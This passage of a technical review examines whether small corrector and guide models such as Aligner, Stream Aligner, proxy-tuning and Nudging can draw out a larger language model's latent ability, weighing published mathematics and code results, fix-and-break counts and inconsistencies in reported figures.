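A win rate can rise without any change in ability. In one of the paper's examples, a parent is angry that a child has watched forbidden videos, and Alpaca-7B advises taking away the tablet. Aligner's version acknowledges the anger and suggests an open conversation. Most judges would prefer Aligner's version, but Alpaca-7B may well have been able to write it if asked for a kinder reply. When answers are either right or wrong, a judge that cannot solve the problem may prefer a wrong answer because it is more fluent.

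The judging method may also have biased the results. GPT-4 wrote much of the training data and then served as a judge, so the corrector may have learned to produce the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly. The judge's instructions also discouraged ties, which can turn trivial differences into wins and losses. Length is a possible confounder for some models. Claude 2's answers grew from an average of 26 to 90 by the paper's length count, although Llama2-70B-Chat's shrank from 286 to 210. Human judges gave scores similar to GPT-4's in the cases checked, which makes it more likely that people prefer the corrected answers, but these scores also measure only preference.

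An appendix reports results on mathematics and code. On MATH, the 2B and 7B correctors raised GPT-4's score by 0.12% and 0.11%, and the average over all 11 models by 5.2% and 5.8%. The larger corrector did better on seven upstream models and worse on four. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4 gained 0.75% and 1.89%, or about one to three programs. Ji and colleagues suggest that Aligner tends to copy the answer when a question is unlike its training data. That would explain why GPT-4's MATH score barely changed, but they report only net changes. A later comparison on mathematics, with a corrector that works sentence by sentence, is covered with the experiments on that method.

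### Self-correction since 2023

How well a model revises its own work is a useful baseline for any corrector. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often fell when models revised their answers without outside feedback, as in the GPT-4 test on GSM8K mentioned earlier. In another version of that test, GPT-4 revised only the nine answers known to be wrong, and Reitich calculates that it fixed exactly four.

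Later results on mathematics are similar. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions and then showed each model its own answers to revise. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Tests on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also found little change. Human annotators following the same procedure improved from 83% to 88%.

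Models do sometimes notice their mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted an error near the start of a model's solution and let the model continue. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 89.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from 96.4% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 88.0% to 10.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B. Continuing a solution differs from reviewing one, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Still, the result is discouraging for small correctors, because the smallest models recovered least often.

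Code is a clearer exception. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 116 recent competitive programming problems. Each model then revised its own and the other's programs without running them. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own programs and broke 6, which raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude fixed 3 of its own and broke 3. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude had already caught most of its visible errors while writing, since it took more than twice as long per problem.

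### Counting fixed and broken answers

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran the broadest test of one model rewriting another's answers. They formed 48 pairs from 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and each model in a pair corrected the other. The tasks covered competition mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and a program graded all the answers. The corrector saw the question and the full draft, was told that the draft might be right or wrong, and wrote a complete final answer. These were general-purpose models following a prompt, so a trained corrector such as Aligner might behave differently.

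In the 48 cases where the weaker model corrected the stronger one, the pair did significantly worse than the upstream model alone in 22, significantly better in 8, and about the same in 18. On average, the pair scored 1.6 points lower. Claim 1, that the pair does worse than the upstream model alone, is therefore true of many pairs but not all. It holds more often when the gap between the models is large. Of the 13 pairs with a gap of at least 14 points, 10 did significantly worse, compared with 12 of the other 35. In the worst case Zhang and Shrestha highlight, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's programming score by 12 points.

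The table gives fix and break rates calculated from the published counts. The rows for Zhang and Shrestha use averages over 12 pairs, and the rows for Xiang and colleagues each describe one pair.

| Corrector and upstream model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker corrects stronger (Zhang and Shrestha) | Mathematics | 70.6% | 69.3% | 4% | 4% |
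| Weaker corrects stronger (Zhang and Shrestha) | Code | 40.7% | 36.7% | 4% | 16% |
| Stronger corrects weaker (Zhang and Shrestha) | Mathematics | 55.8% | 66.1% | 27% | 3% |
| Stronger corrects weaker (Zhang and Shrestha) | Code | 34.6% | 37.3% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 corrects Claude Opus 4.7 (Xiang and colleagues) | Code | 91.4% | 82.8% | 30% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 corrects GPT-5.5 (Xiang and colleagues) | Code | 71.6% | 89.7% | 79% | 6% |

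In mathematics, weaker correctors mostly left answers unchanged. They broke right answers at about the same rate as they fixed wrong ones, and because there were more right answers, the pair did slightly worse than the upstream model alone. They did much more damage in code, where deleting one line can make a program fail. Xiang and colleagues also found cases where GPT-5.5 replaced a working program with a new design that failed. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failures but broke 13 of its 106 successes. GPT-5.5 is good at programming, so an add-on does not have to be tiny to make a strong upstream model's results worse.

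A proper test of claim 2 keeps the upstream model's answers fixed and changes the corrector. GPT-5.5's programs had a final pass rate of 84.5% when GPT-5.5 corrected them and 89.7% when Claude did. Claude's programs reached 82.8% with GPT-5.5 as the corrector and 91.4% with Claude. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) also compares correctors, using the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 216 of 1,000 arithmetic word problems wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed 92 of these, Qwen2.5-7B fixed 27 and Qwen2.5-14B fixed 23, and none of them made a right answer wrong in those runs. The corrector's ability clearly matters, but parameter count is an unreliable measure of it, since the 14B model did no better than the 7B one.

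Large gains from strong correctors can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by 33.2 points, but it would have scored 6.4 points higher by answering the questions itself. On average, pairs with a stronger corrector scored 3.1 points below the corrector alone. Most of the gain in such pairs comes from the corrector's own ability, as claim 3 predicts. The eight pairs in which a weaker corrector improved a stronger upstream model are counterexamples to claim 3, because they outscored both models working alone.

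### Why correctors follow wrong drafts

A corrector can do worse with a draft than it does alone, because it tends to follow the draft even though it could ignore it. Zhang and Shrestha give the example of counting the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. There are 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 by itself, but after reading Llama's draft it wrote down the correct limit, 31, copied the list that ended at 29, and answered 10.

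On questions that the corrector had solved by itself but the drafting model had not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the corrector was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Reviewing a draft did not in itself cause these losses, because correctors that were shown their own drafts in mathematics kept 99.8% of these right answers. Asking the corrector to commit to its own answer before considering the draft did not help.

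Longer reasoning partly helped. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of the right answers that Llama-3.1-8B had missed, up from 77%, but still scored 2.8 points lower than it did alone. When both models in a pair reasoned at length, each solved 96% to 98% of the problems on its own, and correction changed the stronger model's score by less than a point. The large losses in the main experiment may overstate the problem for current reasoning models, at least on math problems of this difficulty.

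A model that can solve a problem may still fail to correct a wrong solution to it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a case where Qwen2.5-72B-Math failed to repair the first wrong step in a student's solution, although it got the same step right when solving the problem from scratch. Small models can repair many errors when told that a solution is wrong. In *SMRC*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to correct wrong solutions and got right answers for 61% of those based on GSM8K, but only 19% of those written by real high-school students. These tests don't measure whether a model can recognise solutions that need no change, which is the harder part of correction.

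The questions most relevant to latent capability are those that both models get wrong alone but the pair gets right. In Zhang and Shrestha's data, these made up 1.4% of questions with a weaker corrector and 2.9% with a stronger one. In another 1.9%, both models were right alone but the pair was wrong. Some of the successes may be luck, because each model had only one attempt at each question and the upstream model might have solved it on a second try.

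### Deciding when to leave an answer alone

One way to avoid breaking good answers is to make them harder to replace. Xia's system keeps the draft by default. Simple programs check the draft's arithmetic and whether it uses the quantities in the problem. Only drafts that these checks flag go to a second model, which writes up to three new solutions. A new solution replaces the draft only if it passes further checks.

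On GSM8K, the upstream model DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 58 of 1,319 problems wrong. The guarded system corrected 17 of those answers and made no right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.9%. When the second model solved every problem from scratch, it corrected 13 answers but made 47 right ones wrong, for an accuracy of 93.0%. The two models together therefore scored higher than either did alone, contrary to claim 3. When Xia kept the checks and the number of attempts but hid the draft and the diagnosis from the second model, it corrected 12 answers and made 3 right ones wrong. This suggests that the draft contained something useful, though the difference is only a few problems, and repeat runs of the guarded system occasionally made a right answer wrong.

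*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses selective correction, with GPT-4o correcting the small model Phi-3's answers to algebra word problems. Among the answers the system flagged as suspicious, GPT-4o fixed 75.7% of the wrong ones and kept 92.5% of the right ones, raising accuracy from 31.2% to 80.9%. This gain is little evidence of hidden ability in Phi-3, because GPT-4o is a much stronger model.

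Outside evidence can make correction even safer. *CounterRefine* (2026) searches for documents that might contradict a draft answer to a factual question before deciding whether to revise it. With Claude as the model, it corrected 180 wrong answers and made only 8 right answers wrong. However, the documents supply facts that the model may never have learned, so the method adds knowledge to the model's answers rather than drawing out an ability it already had.

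## Experiments in which a small model corrects each sentence as it is written

Lou and colleagues designed Stream Aligner to use more of the upstream model's knowledge than Aligner does, and so to depend less on the ability of the small add-on model. The add-on corrects one sentence at a time, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. If the idea works, the add-on only has to repair single steps while the upstream model writes the rest of the answer.

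In Lou and colleagues' comparison, Stream Aligner improves mathematics performance more than Aligner does. It is much less clear that its gains come from the upstream model's own ability, and some of the reported figures conflict.

### The correction loop

In each round, the upstream model reads the question and the text so far and writes the next sentence. The corrector reads all of this and writes a replacement, which may be an exact copy. The program adds the replacement to the text and discards the original. The loop stops when the corrector returns nothing or the text reaches a maximum length.

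One of Lou and colleagues' training examples asks for the remainder after dividing the base-12 number 1531 by 8. The solution begins with a plan, which is to convert the number to base 10 by multiplying each digit by the right power of 12. The plan is sound, so a corrector should copy it. The next sentence contains a mistake:

1·12³ + 5·12² + 3·12 + 1 = 2989.

The correction writes out the products, 1728 + 720 + 36 + 1, and gives the right total, 2485. In the loop, the upstream model would then continue from 2485. Since 2485 = 8 × 310 + 5, the remainder is 5.

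Here the upstream model supplies the plan and the division, but the corrector has to do the multiplication and addition, so it helps only if it can do that arithmetic. The uncorrected total, 2989, happens to leave the same remainder of 5, because the two totals differ by 504, which is 63 × 8. The upstream model could therefore have reached the right answer without any correction, and a test that grades only final answers would not count this repair as an improvement.

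The training loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the corrector works on a single sentence and also receives the text so far. The rule for writing the corrected sentences was "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." Keeping the good sentences matters most for long solutions. In the earlier ten-step example, a gain turned into a loss when the corrector broke 3% of the correct steps instead of 1%.

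On mathematics, Lou and colleagues ran the corrector with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. This may have interfered with copying. Depending on how the software applies the penalty, it can discourage a model from repeating the numbers in the sentence it is supposed to copy.

### Training data and test problems

The mathematics training set has 3,504 problems from the three easiest difficulty levels of MATH. Llama and Alpaca models generated the original sentences, and GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat generated the corrections. Lou and colleagues built their main correctors from Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama3-8B and also tried versions with 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.

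They tested the pairs on 700 problems drawn at random from the same three levels of MATH's separate test set. GPT-4 compared each final answer with the known one and was instructed not to do any reasoning itself. The gain is the pair's accuracy minus the upstream model's accuracy, in percentage points. This measures ability much better than the preference scores behind Aligner's main results, because a wrong answer gets no credit for being more fluent. But the gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers the corrector fixed and how many it made wrong.

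The results also cover only fairly easy problems. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that small correctors have trouble with very difficult inputs unlike their training data.

### Gains on mathematics

| Upstream model | Method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8B Stream Aligner | +3.5 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B Stream Aligner, 15 rounds | +3.6 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B Stream Aligner, best of the next 5 rounds | +4.1 |
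| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8B Stream Aligner | +11.3 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2B Stream Aligner | +6.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Stream Aligner, as compared with retraining | +5.8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on good answers | −0.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Direct preference optimisation | +0.3 |

The gains on the smaller upstream model are too large to be luck. An improvement of 11.3 points on 700 problems means 79 more correct answers overall, which is statistically significant no matter how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

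The 3.5-point gain on the 70B model amounts to a net of about 25 more correct answers. It can be distinguished from chance only if fewer than about 160 answers changed between right and wrong. If the corrector fixed 25 answers and broke none, the standard error is 0.7 points and the gain is clearly real. If it fixed 100 and broke 75, the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95% range just includes zero. Some answers would change even if the upstream model just tried again, because the models choose tokens at random.

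At least for easy problems and with enough rounds of correction, these results contradict claim 1, that the pair does worse than the upstream model alone. When the upstream model is small, they support claim 2, that the gain depends on the add-on. The 8B corrector improved Llama3-8B-Instruct nearly twice as much as the 2B corrector did, but took about twice as long. The two correctors come from different model families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference in gains.

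On the 70B upstream model, the size of the corrector made almost no difference. The 4.1-point result is only about four problems better than the 8B corrector's, and it is the highest of five further rounds. Lou and colleagues take this narrow gap as evidence that Stream Aligner brings out the upstream model's knowledge. The gap could also be narrow because the 70B corrector started as a copy of the upstream model, so it probably fails on many of the same problems. Another possible reason is that a 70B model makes few mistakes on problems this easy, which would leave any corrector little to fix.

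Lou and colleagues also trained Aligner on the same mathematics prompts and compared it with Stream Aligner, using Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream model. A 2B Stream Aligner did about as well as a 70B Aligner. At every size, Stream Aligner also did better than proxy-tuning, in which a small model adjusts the large model's token choices. These results are the most direct evidence that correcting each sentence reduces the need for a capable add-on.

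The comparison is less decisive than the difference between 2B and 70B makes it seem. The largest gain that Lou and colleagues report for this upstream model is about 4 points, so a dozen problems can make two methods look equal or unequal. Splitting a solution into sentences can also produce several training examples where whole-answer correction produces one. Stream Aligner may therefore have learned more from the same problems, which would be a practical advantage but not evidence of better elicitation.

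### Where the improvement comes from

The corrector may have learned some mathematics from the strong models that wrote the corrections. Two of the three annotators were much larger than the 8B upstream model, and GPT-4 presumably was too. If what it learned explains the gain, the corrector is passing on new ability instead of drawing out what the upstream model already had.

The retraining results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on answers to the same prompts barely changed its accuracy. The fine-tuned model can also stand in for the 8B corrector working alone, and the pair beat it by at least 6 points. This contradicts claim 3, that a pair cannot outperform its add-on. The result on the 70B model also contradicts claim 3, unless the 8B corrector is somehow better at mathematics than Llama3-70B-Instruct.

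Still, the pair could outperform both of its members without revealing any latent capability. For example, the corrector might catch arithmetic slips that the upstream model already avoids on two-thirds of its attempts. Average gains on 700 problems cannot rule this out.

Lou and colleagues describe a variation that seems directly relevant to how much each model contributes. The corrector continues the answer to the end instead of returning it to the upstream model after each sentence, and a final round of correction follows. On mathematics, this version did as well as the normal loop or better. It beat the upstream model after one round, while the normal loop needed six. If a small model can take over that early without any loss, the upstream model's later sentences contribute very little.

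However, two details suggest that the description may be wrong. Lou and colleagues say this version needs more computation, which is strange if the smaller model takes over the writing. It also scores exactly 0.0 at round zero in their tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, as one would expect if the upstream model had written the whole answer and was being compared with itself.

If the upstream model is the one that continues, the result means nearly the opposite. Correcting one early sentence would be enough to improve the rest of the upstream model's solution, which is what an elicitation method should do. This would fit Lou and colleagues' suggestion that success in mathematics may depend on a few key steps. The experiment is potentially the most informative in the paper, but it cannot support either interpretation while its design is in doubt.

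The normal loop probably starts slowly because each round adds only one sentence, so a solution that stops after three rounds often contains no answer to grade. An uncorrected solution would also score better as more of it was written, so the rise in accuracy over successive rounds is weak evidence for Lou and colleagues' view that more correction helps.

Because all the upstream models were instruction-tuned, the experiments also leave open how much sentence-by-sentence correction could draw from a base model.

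Lou and colleagues also studied a corrector trained on mathematics and found a direction in its internal activations that separates copying from correcting. Adding more or less of this direction changed, roughly linearly, how much of each sentence the corrector rewrote. Ji and colleagues had found the same in Aligner. In principle, users could turn correction down for a strong upstream model, whose sentences are mostly right. But the measurements cover only how much text changed, and a corrector that edits less may also miss more errors.

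### Conflicts in the reported figures

The paper reports a gain of 11.3 points on Llama3-8B-Instruct when comparing corrector sizes, but 5.8 points when comparing the method with retraining. The lower figure is close to the 2B corrector's 6.1, so it may come from that model, or from a different number of rounds. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of 19.0% for mathematics without explaining it. All of these figures show an improvement, but they differ by a factor of two or three, so the size of the effect is unclear.

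The results on safety and helpfulness have larger problems. They come from tests in which a 2B Stream Aligner corrected Llama2-70B-Chat, scored by wins minus losses as in Aligner's tests.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

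In six of the first seven columns, the corrected answers were more harmful than the originals. The preprint's abstract reports the scores from round 7, 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness. Lou and colleagues' published abstract instead gives 76.1% and 36.0%, the best scores in each row. These come from different rounds, so no single setting achieved both.

The preprint describes a test set of 700 prompts, but the scores cannot come from 700 comparisons. With that many, a lead of 288 wins gives 41.1% and a lead of 289 gives 41.3%, so a score of 41.2% is impossible. The jump from −12.0% to 36.0% between neighbouring rounds suggests that the actual number of comparisons was much smaller. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation.

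The paper's comparison with Aligner on helpfulness and harmlessness is also doubtful. It gives Aligner 21.3% and 7.2%, exactly the scores that Ji and colleagues reported for their 2B corrector on HarmfulQA in 2024. Lou and colleagues say in one place that their own test questions come from BeaverTails and in another that they come from PKU-SafeRLHF. On BeaverTails, the 2B Aligner had scored 17.8% and 5.5%. Lou and colleagues seem to have reused the HarmfulQA scores, in which case the two methods answered different questions. The mathematics comparison does not have this problem, because Lou and colleagues retrained Aligner for it themselves.

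### Continuing from someone else's sentence

Sentence-by-sentence correction requires the upstream model to make good use of text it did not write and to recover when that text is wrong. Ordinary tests do not measure these abilities. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) proposes a test for each. One inserts misleading reasoning into a model's solution and checks whether the model recovers. The other inserts helpful reasoning and checks whether the model builds on it. An upstream model that did badly on the second test would benefit little from corrections, even if they were perfect.

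When the corrector introduces an error into a sentence, the upstream model is in the same position as the models that Silver and colleagues tested with planted errors, such as 1.5 changed to 15 or a switched operator. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than half its accuracy in that test, so an unreliable corrector could greatly reduce the accuracy of a similar model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Woodpecker Distillation*, tested whether a weaker model's help benefits a stronger model more than trying again does. The stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 53.4% of 1,763 mathematics problems, and the weaker one, Gemma-3-4B, solved 36.8%. They took the problems that Qwen failed when it always chose its most probable token, and cut off its solutions partway. Qwen then continued from the same point either directly or after reading short guidance from Gemma, with the same number of attempts in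 both cases.

Qwen had failed about 822 problems. Without help, it solved 199 of them (24.2%) in at least one of 16 attempts. With Gemma's guidance, it solved 215 (26.2%). Counting only the repaired failures would have credited Gemma with all 215, although Qwen solved nearly as many alone.

The difference of 16 problems is encouraging but small. It would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 67 problems had different outcomes with and without guidance. On AIME 2025, a competition set with 30 problems, guidance added only one solution. That is a larger percentage gain, from 57.1% to 61.9%, because the percentages cover only the 21 problems Qwen had failed.

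Lou and colleagues' averages do not have quite the same weakness, because a fresh attempt turns some right answers wrong as well as some wrong ones right. But any claim about individual problems still needs the control.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the improvement permanent. At each chosen point in a solution, they sorted Gemma's suggestions by whether each one led Qwen to the right answer. They compared how the good and bad suggestions changed Qwen's next-token probabilities, and trained Qwen to move towards the effect of the good ones without seeing any suggestion. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%, a gain of about 25 problems. When Qwen supplied the suggestions itself, its average accuracy stayed at 53.4%.

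This modestly supports the hope behind weak add-ons. A model that is worse at mathematics overall seems to contribute something that the stronger model's own suggestions lack. However, the training used known answers to sort good suggestions from bad ones, so some of the useful information came from outside the two models.

### Having the upstream model rewrite its own steps

It is easier to tell which model's ability produced a correction when the add-on writes none of the solution. In *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024), a verifier estimates the probability that each step leads to the right answer. The system treats the first step whose probability is below a set threshold, and every step after it, as wrong. The upstream model then rewrites the solution from that point, using the verifier's probabilities as feedback, and the process repeats until every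 step passes.

In the base-12 problem, a verifier might flag the line ending in 2989, but the upstream model would have to find 2485 itself. A gain from this method is therefore better evidence of the upstream model's ability than a gain from Stream Aligner. However, the method cannot fix a step that the upstream model always gets wrong. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method with a similar rule. It checks the key claims in a solution in order, stops at the first one that fails and begins the correction there.

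Some developers may not need an add-on to correct a model's reasoning. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to flag its own wrong steps and write replacements. The training first improves the model's individual reasoning steps, because errors in judging a step and errors in rewriting it can compound. However, this training changes the model's weights, and the main advantage of an add-on is that it leaves them unchanged.

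Other methods with similar descriptions provide less evidence about whether a small add-on limits a large model. In *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026), a large model guides a small one step by step. The large model is told to silently solve enough of the problem to judge the current step, then state the exact formula or calculation the small model should write. Any improvement could easily come from the large model's ability. *DiffPO* (2025) calls its add-on "sentence-level", but the add-on refines the complete output in several passes, so it belongs with the whole-answer correctors.

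All of these methods work only if the upstream model writes out its reasoning, since a corrector can only repair steps that appear in the text. This may become more restrictive, because Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their base models get better at predicting text. When such a model gives only a final answer, correcting it sentence by sentence is the same as correcting the whole answer.

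## Experiments in which a small model guides the choice of tokens

Most experiments with guides use true base models as their upstream models, so their results are more direct evidence of what an add-on can draw out of pretraining than results from correctors are. But a base model often fails to answer a plain question properly, so its starting score in mathematics can be close to zero for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Any guide that gets it to answer will then look impressive.

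### Adding the effect of tuning to a larger model

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, combine three models: a large base model, a small base model and a tuned version of the small one. At every token, each model computes logits for the text so far. The program then adds to the large model's logits whatever tuning changed in the small model's:

s = s_large + (s_small,tuned − s_small,base).

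Proxy-tuning adds the changes that tuning made to a small model's logits to the logits of a large model. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the large model gives them logits of 2.0 and 1.0, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. If tuning lowered the small model's logit for the first token by 0.5 and raised its logit for the second by 2.0, the new logits are 1.5 and 3.0, and the second token's probability rises to 82%. Where tuning left the small model's logits unchanged, the large model's probabilities stay the same. The method requires a shared vocabulary and access to the large model's logits, but it does not change the large model's weights.

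Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues had already proposed the same arithmetic in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) and connected it to the theory of reweighting. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small base model's, and the logarithm of that ratio acts as the reward.

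However, the ratio reflects how the small model, rather than the large one, would finish the answer. If tuning taught the small model to avoid an algebraic shortcut that it usually gets wrong, the offset will steer the large model away from the shortcut too, even if the large model could use it correctly.

In Liu and colleagues' best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter chat model guided the base model Llama2-70B, and the pair recovered 88% of the gap between that base model and its own chat version. This figure is an average over five measures. The pair recovered 100% of the gap on toxicity and 121% on one measure of truthfulness, where it did better than the 70B chat version, but only 53% on GSM8K.

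| Upstream model | 7B guide | Upstream alone | Guide alone | Pair | Upstream after its own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | Chat model | 6.6% | 23.0% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama2-70B | Chat model | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama2-13B | Tuned on GSM8K | 6.6% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama2-70B | Tuned on GSM8K | 9.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% |

In every row, the pair outscored both of its models, which contradicts claim 1 (that the pair does worse than the upstream model alone) and claim 3 (that it cannot beat the add-on). The results strongly support claim 2 (that the gain depends on the add-on). With the 70B model fixed, replacing the chat guide with one trained on GSM8K's training problems raised the pair's score by 21.9 points. Both guides have 7 billion parameters, so the difference comes from what they had learned.

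Pairing with the guide also loses much of the larger model's advantage. Moving from 13B to 70B raised the chat-tuned upstream model's score by 19.4 points but the pair's score by only 5.6.

In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Llama2-13B alone answered $16. With the chat guide, it subtracted the three eggs and then the four, leaving nine, and answered $18. Liu and colleagues found that across many answers the guide mostly promoted words that set out reasoning or belong to the chat model's style. A base model that answers with only a number may well be able to do the subtraction, and the 9.6% score is a poor estimate of its ability.

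### Separating the size of pretraining from the size of tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used the arithmetic, which they call emulated fine-tuning, to study which abilities come from which stage of training. They combined a large model's pretraining with a small model's tuning, and the reverse, in three families of models (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon). They tested these combinations on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and daily life.

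Enlarging only the pretrained model mainly made answers more factual, and enlarging only the tuned model mainly made them more helpful. In one illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model names a place, as the user wants, but the wrong one. The large base model gives a high probability to the right city, but also to his year of birth. Combining the two models yields the right city.

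On average, a large base model guided by a small model achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small chat model and the large one. GPT-4 judged the answers, and this measurement is noisy. On 100 checked answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. When the researchers carefully examined 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them.

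Mitchell and colleagues did not test mathematics, but their scoring method is useful for it. They set the zero point at the guide's own score, whereas Liu and colleagues set it at the untuned base model's. Starting from the guide's score measures what the large model adds to the guide and excludes any gain from fixing the base model's failure to answer. On this stricter scale, the GSM8K results for Llama2-70B fall from 53% to 31% with the chat guide, and from 76% to 49% with the guide tuned on GSM8K.

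Calculations may benefit less than facts because a calculation is spread over many tokens. Mitchell and colleagues found that the small chat model and the combined model gave nearly the same probabilities for most tokens and very different ones for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, they differed on the number of calories. A large model can supply a number like that at a single point. In a long calculation, it also has to choose the method, and the guide's preferences affect every step.

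### Guides trained on something new

The results on programming are less favourable. Liu and colleagues used a 7B Llama 2 model as the guide, which its developers had trained further on a large amount of code. On HumanEval, the guide alone solved 68.9% of the problems within ten attempts. Adding Llama2-13B lowered this to 65.7%, and adding Llama2-70B raised it to just 70.7%. On DS-1000, a set of programming questions from Stack Overflow, the guide alone scored 53.6%, compared with 42.8% when paired with Llama2-13B and 50.6% with Llama2-70B.

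Three of the four pairs therefore fit claim 3, although all four did far better than their upstream models alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining does not help once a model has had specialised training. The larger model's predictions about code come from general text, and adding them can dilute the guide's specialised predictions.

A small guiding model can also supply facts that the large model lacks. Liu and colleagues used small models to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, which were presumably not in its training data. A higher score for the pair therefore does not by itself show that the large model had a latent capability, even if its answers are fluent and correct.

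Proxy-tuning may help less when the upstream model has already learned to answer properly, which could explain why Lou and colleagues found it less effective than sentence-by-sentence correction on Llama3-70B-Instruct.

### Letting the guide write only where the base model is uncertain

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used the guide model much less often. They first compared base models with their tuned versions, token by token. When Llama2-70B gave its most likely next token a probability below 10%, its chat version ranked a different token first more than 90% of the time. When the base model was confident, the two mostly agreed. The base model's low confidence therefore shows roughly where tuning would have changed the token.

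Their method, Nudging, uses this as a rule. The base model writes as long as the probability of its most likely token is above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. When it falls below that, the guide supplies one word and the base model continues from there. Fei and colleagues use whole words because the base model can turn a fragment into the wrong word. When the guide supplied only "Sure", Llama 2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Whole words also allow models with different vocabularies to work together.

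In most tests the guide wrote only about 10% of the text, largely phrases such as "So, let's" and list numbers. This share understates its influence, because an opening phrase can determine whether the base model works through a problem or guesses. The guide also determines when the answer ends. It drafts up to 16 tokens each time the program calls it, and if the draft finishes the answer, the program keeps all of it. The guide can therefore write the final line that the grader reads.

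| GSM8K | Upstream alone | Guide alone | Pair | Tuned upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B with a 2B guide | 6.7% | 63.8% | 74.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama-2-70B with a 7B guide | 10.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| OLMo-7B with a 1B guide | 18.8% | 10.2% | 24.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with an 8B guide | 39.7% | 73.3% | 68.5% | 82.8% |

In the first row, Gemma-2-27B's mathematics score rises from 6.7% to 74.6% with a 2-billion-parameter guide. Fei and colleagues also tested the base model without a guide, using a prompt that contained the same three example exchanges for every task, and it scored 70.2%. Most of the tenfold improvement therefore comes from the base model learning from the prompt what an answer should look like.

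The guide recovered 86% of the gap to the tuned model when measured from a baseline of 6.7%, and 29% when measured from 70.2%. The second figure is the better estimate of what the guide added to the model's usable mathematical ability. By this measure, the guide added nothing to Llama-2-70B, which scored 47.3% with the prompt alone and 46.2% with the guide. Liu and colleagues used a different prompt and got 32.0% from proxy-tuning the same base model, so their guide may not have drawn out all the ability that three examples could.

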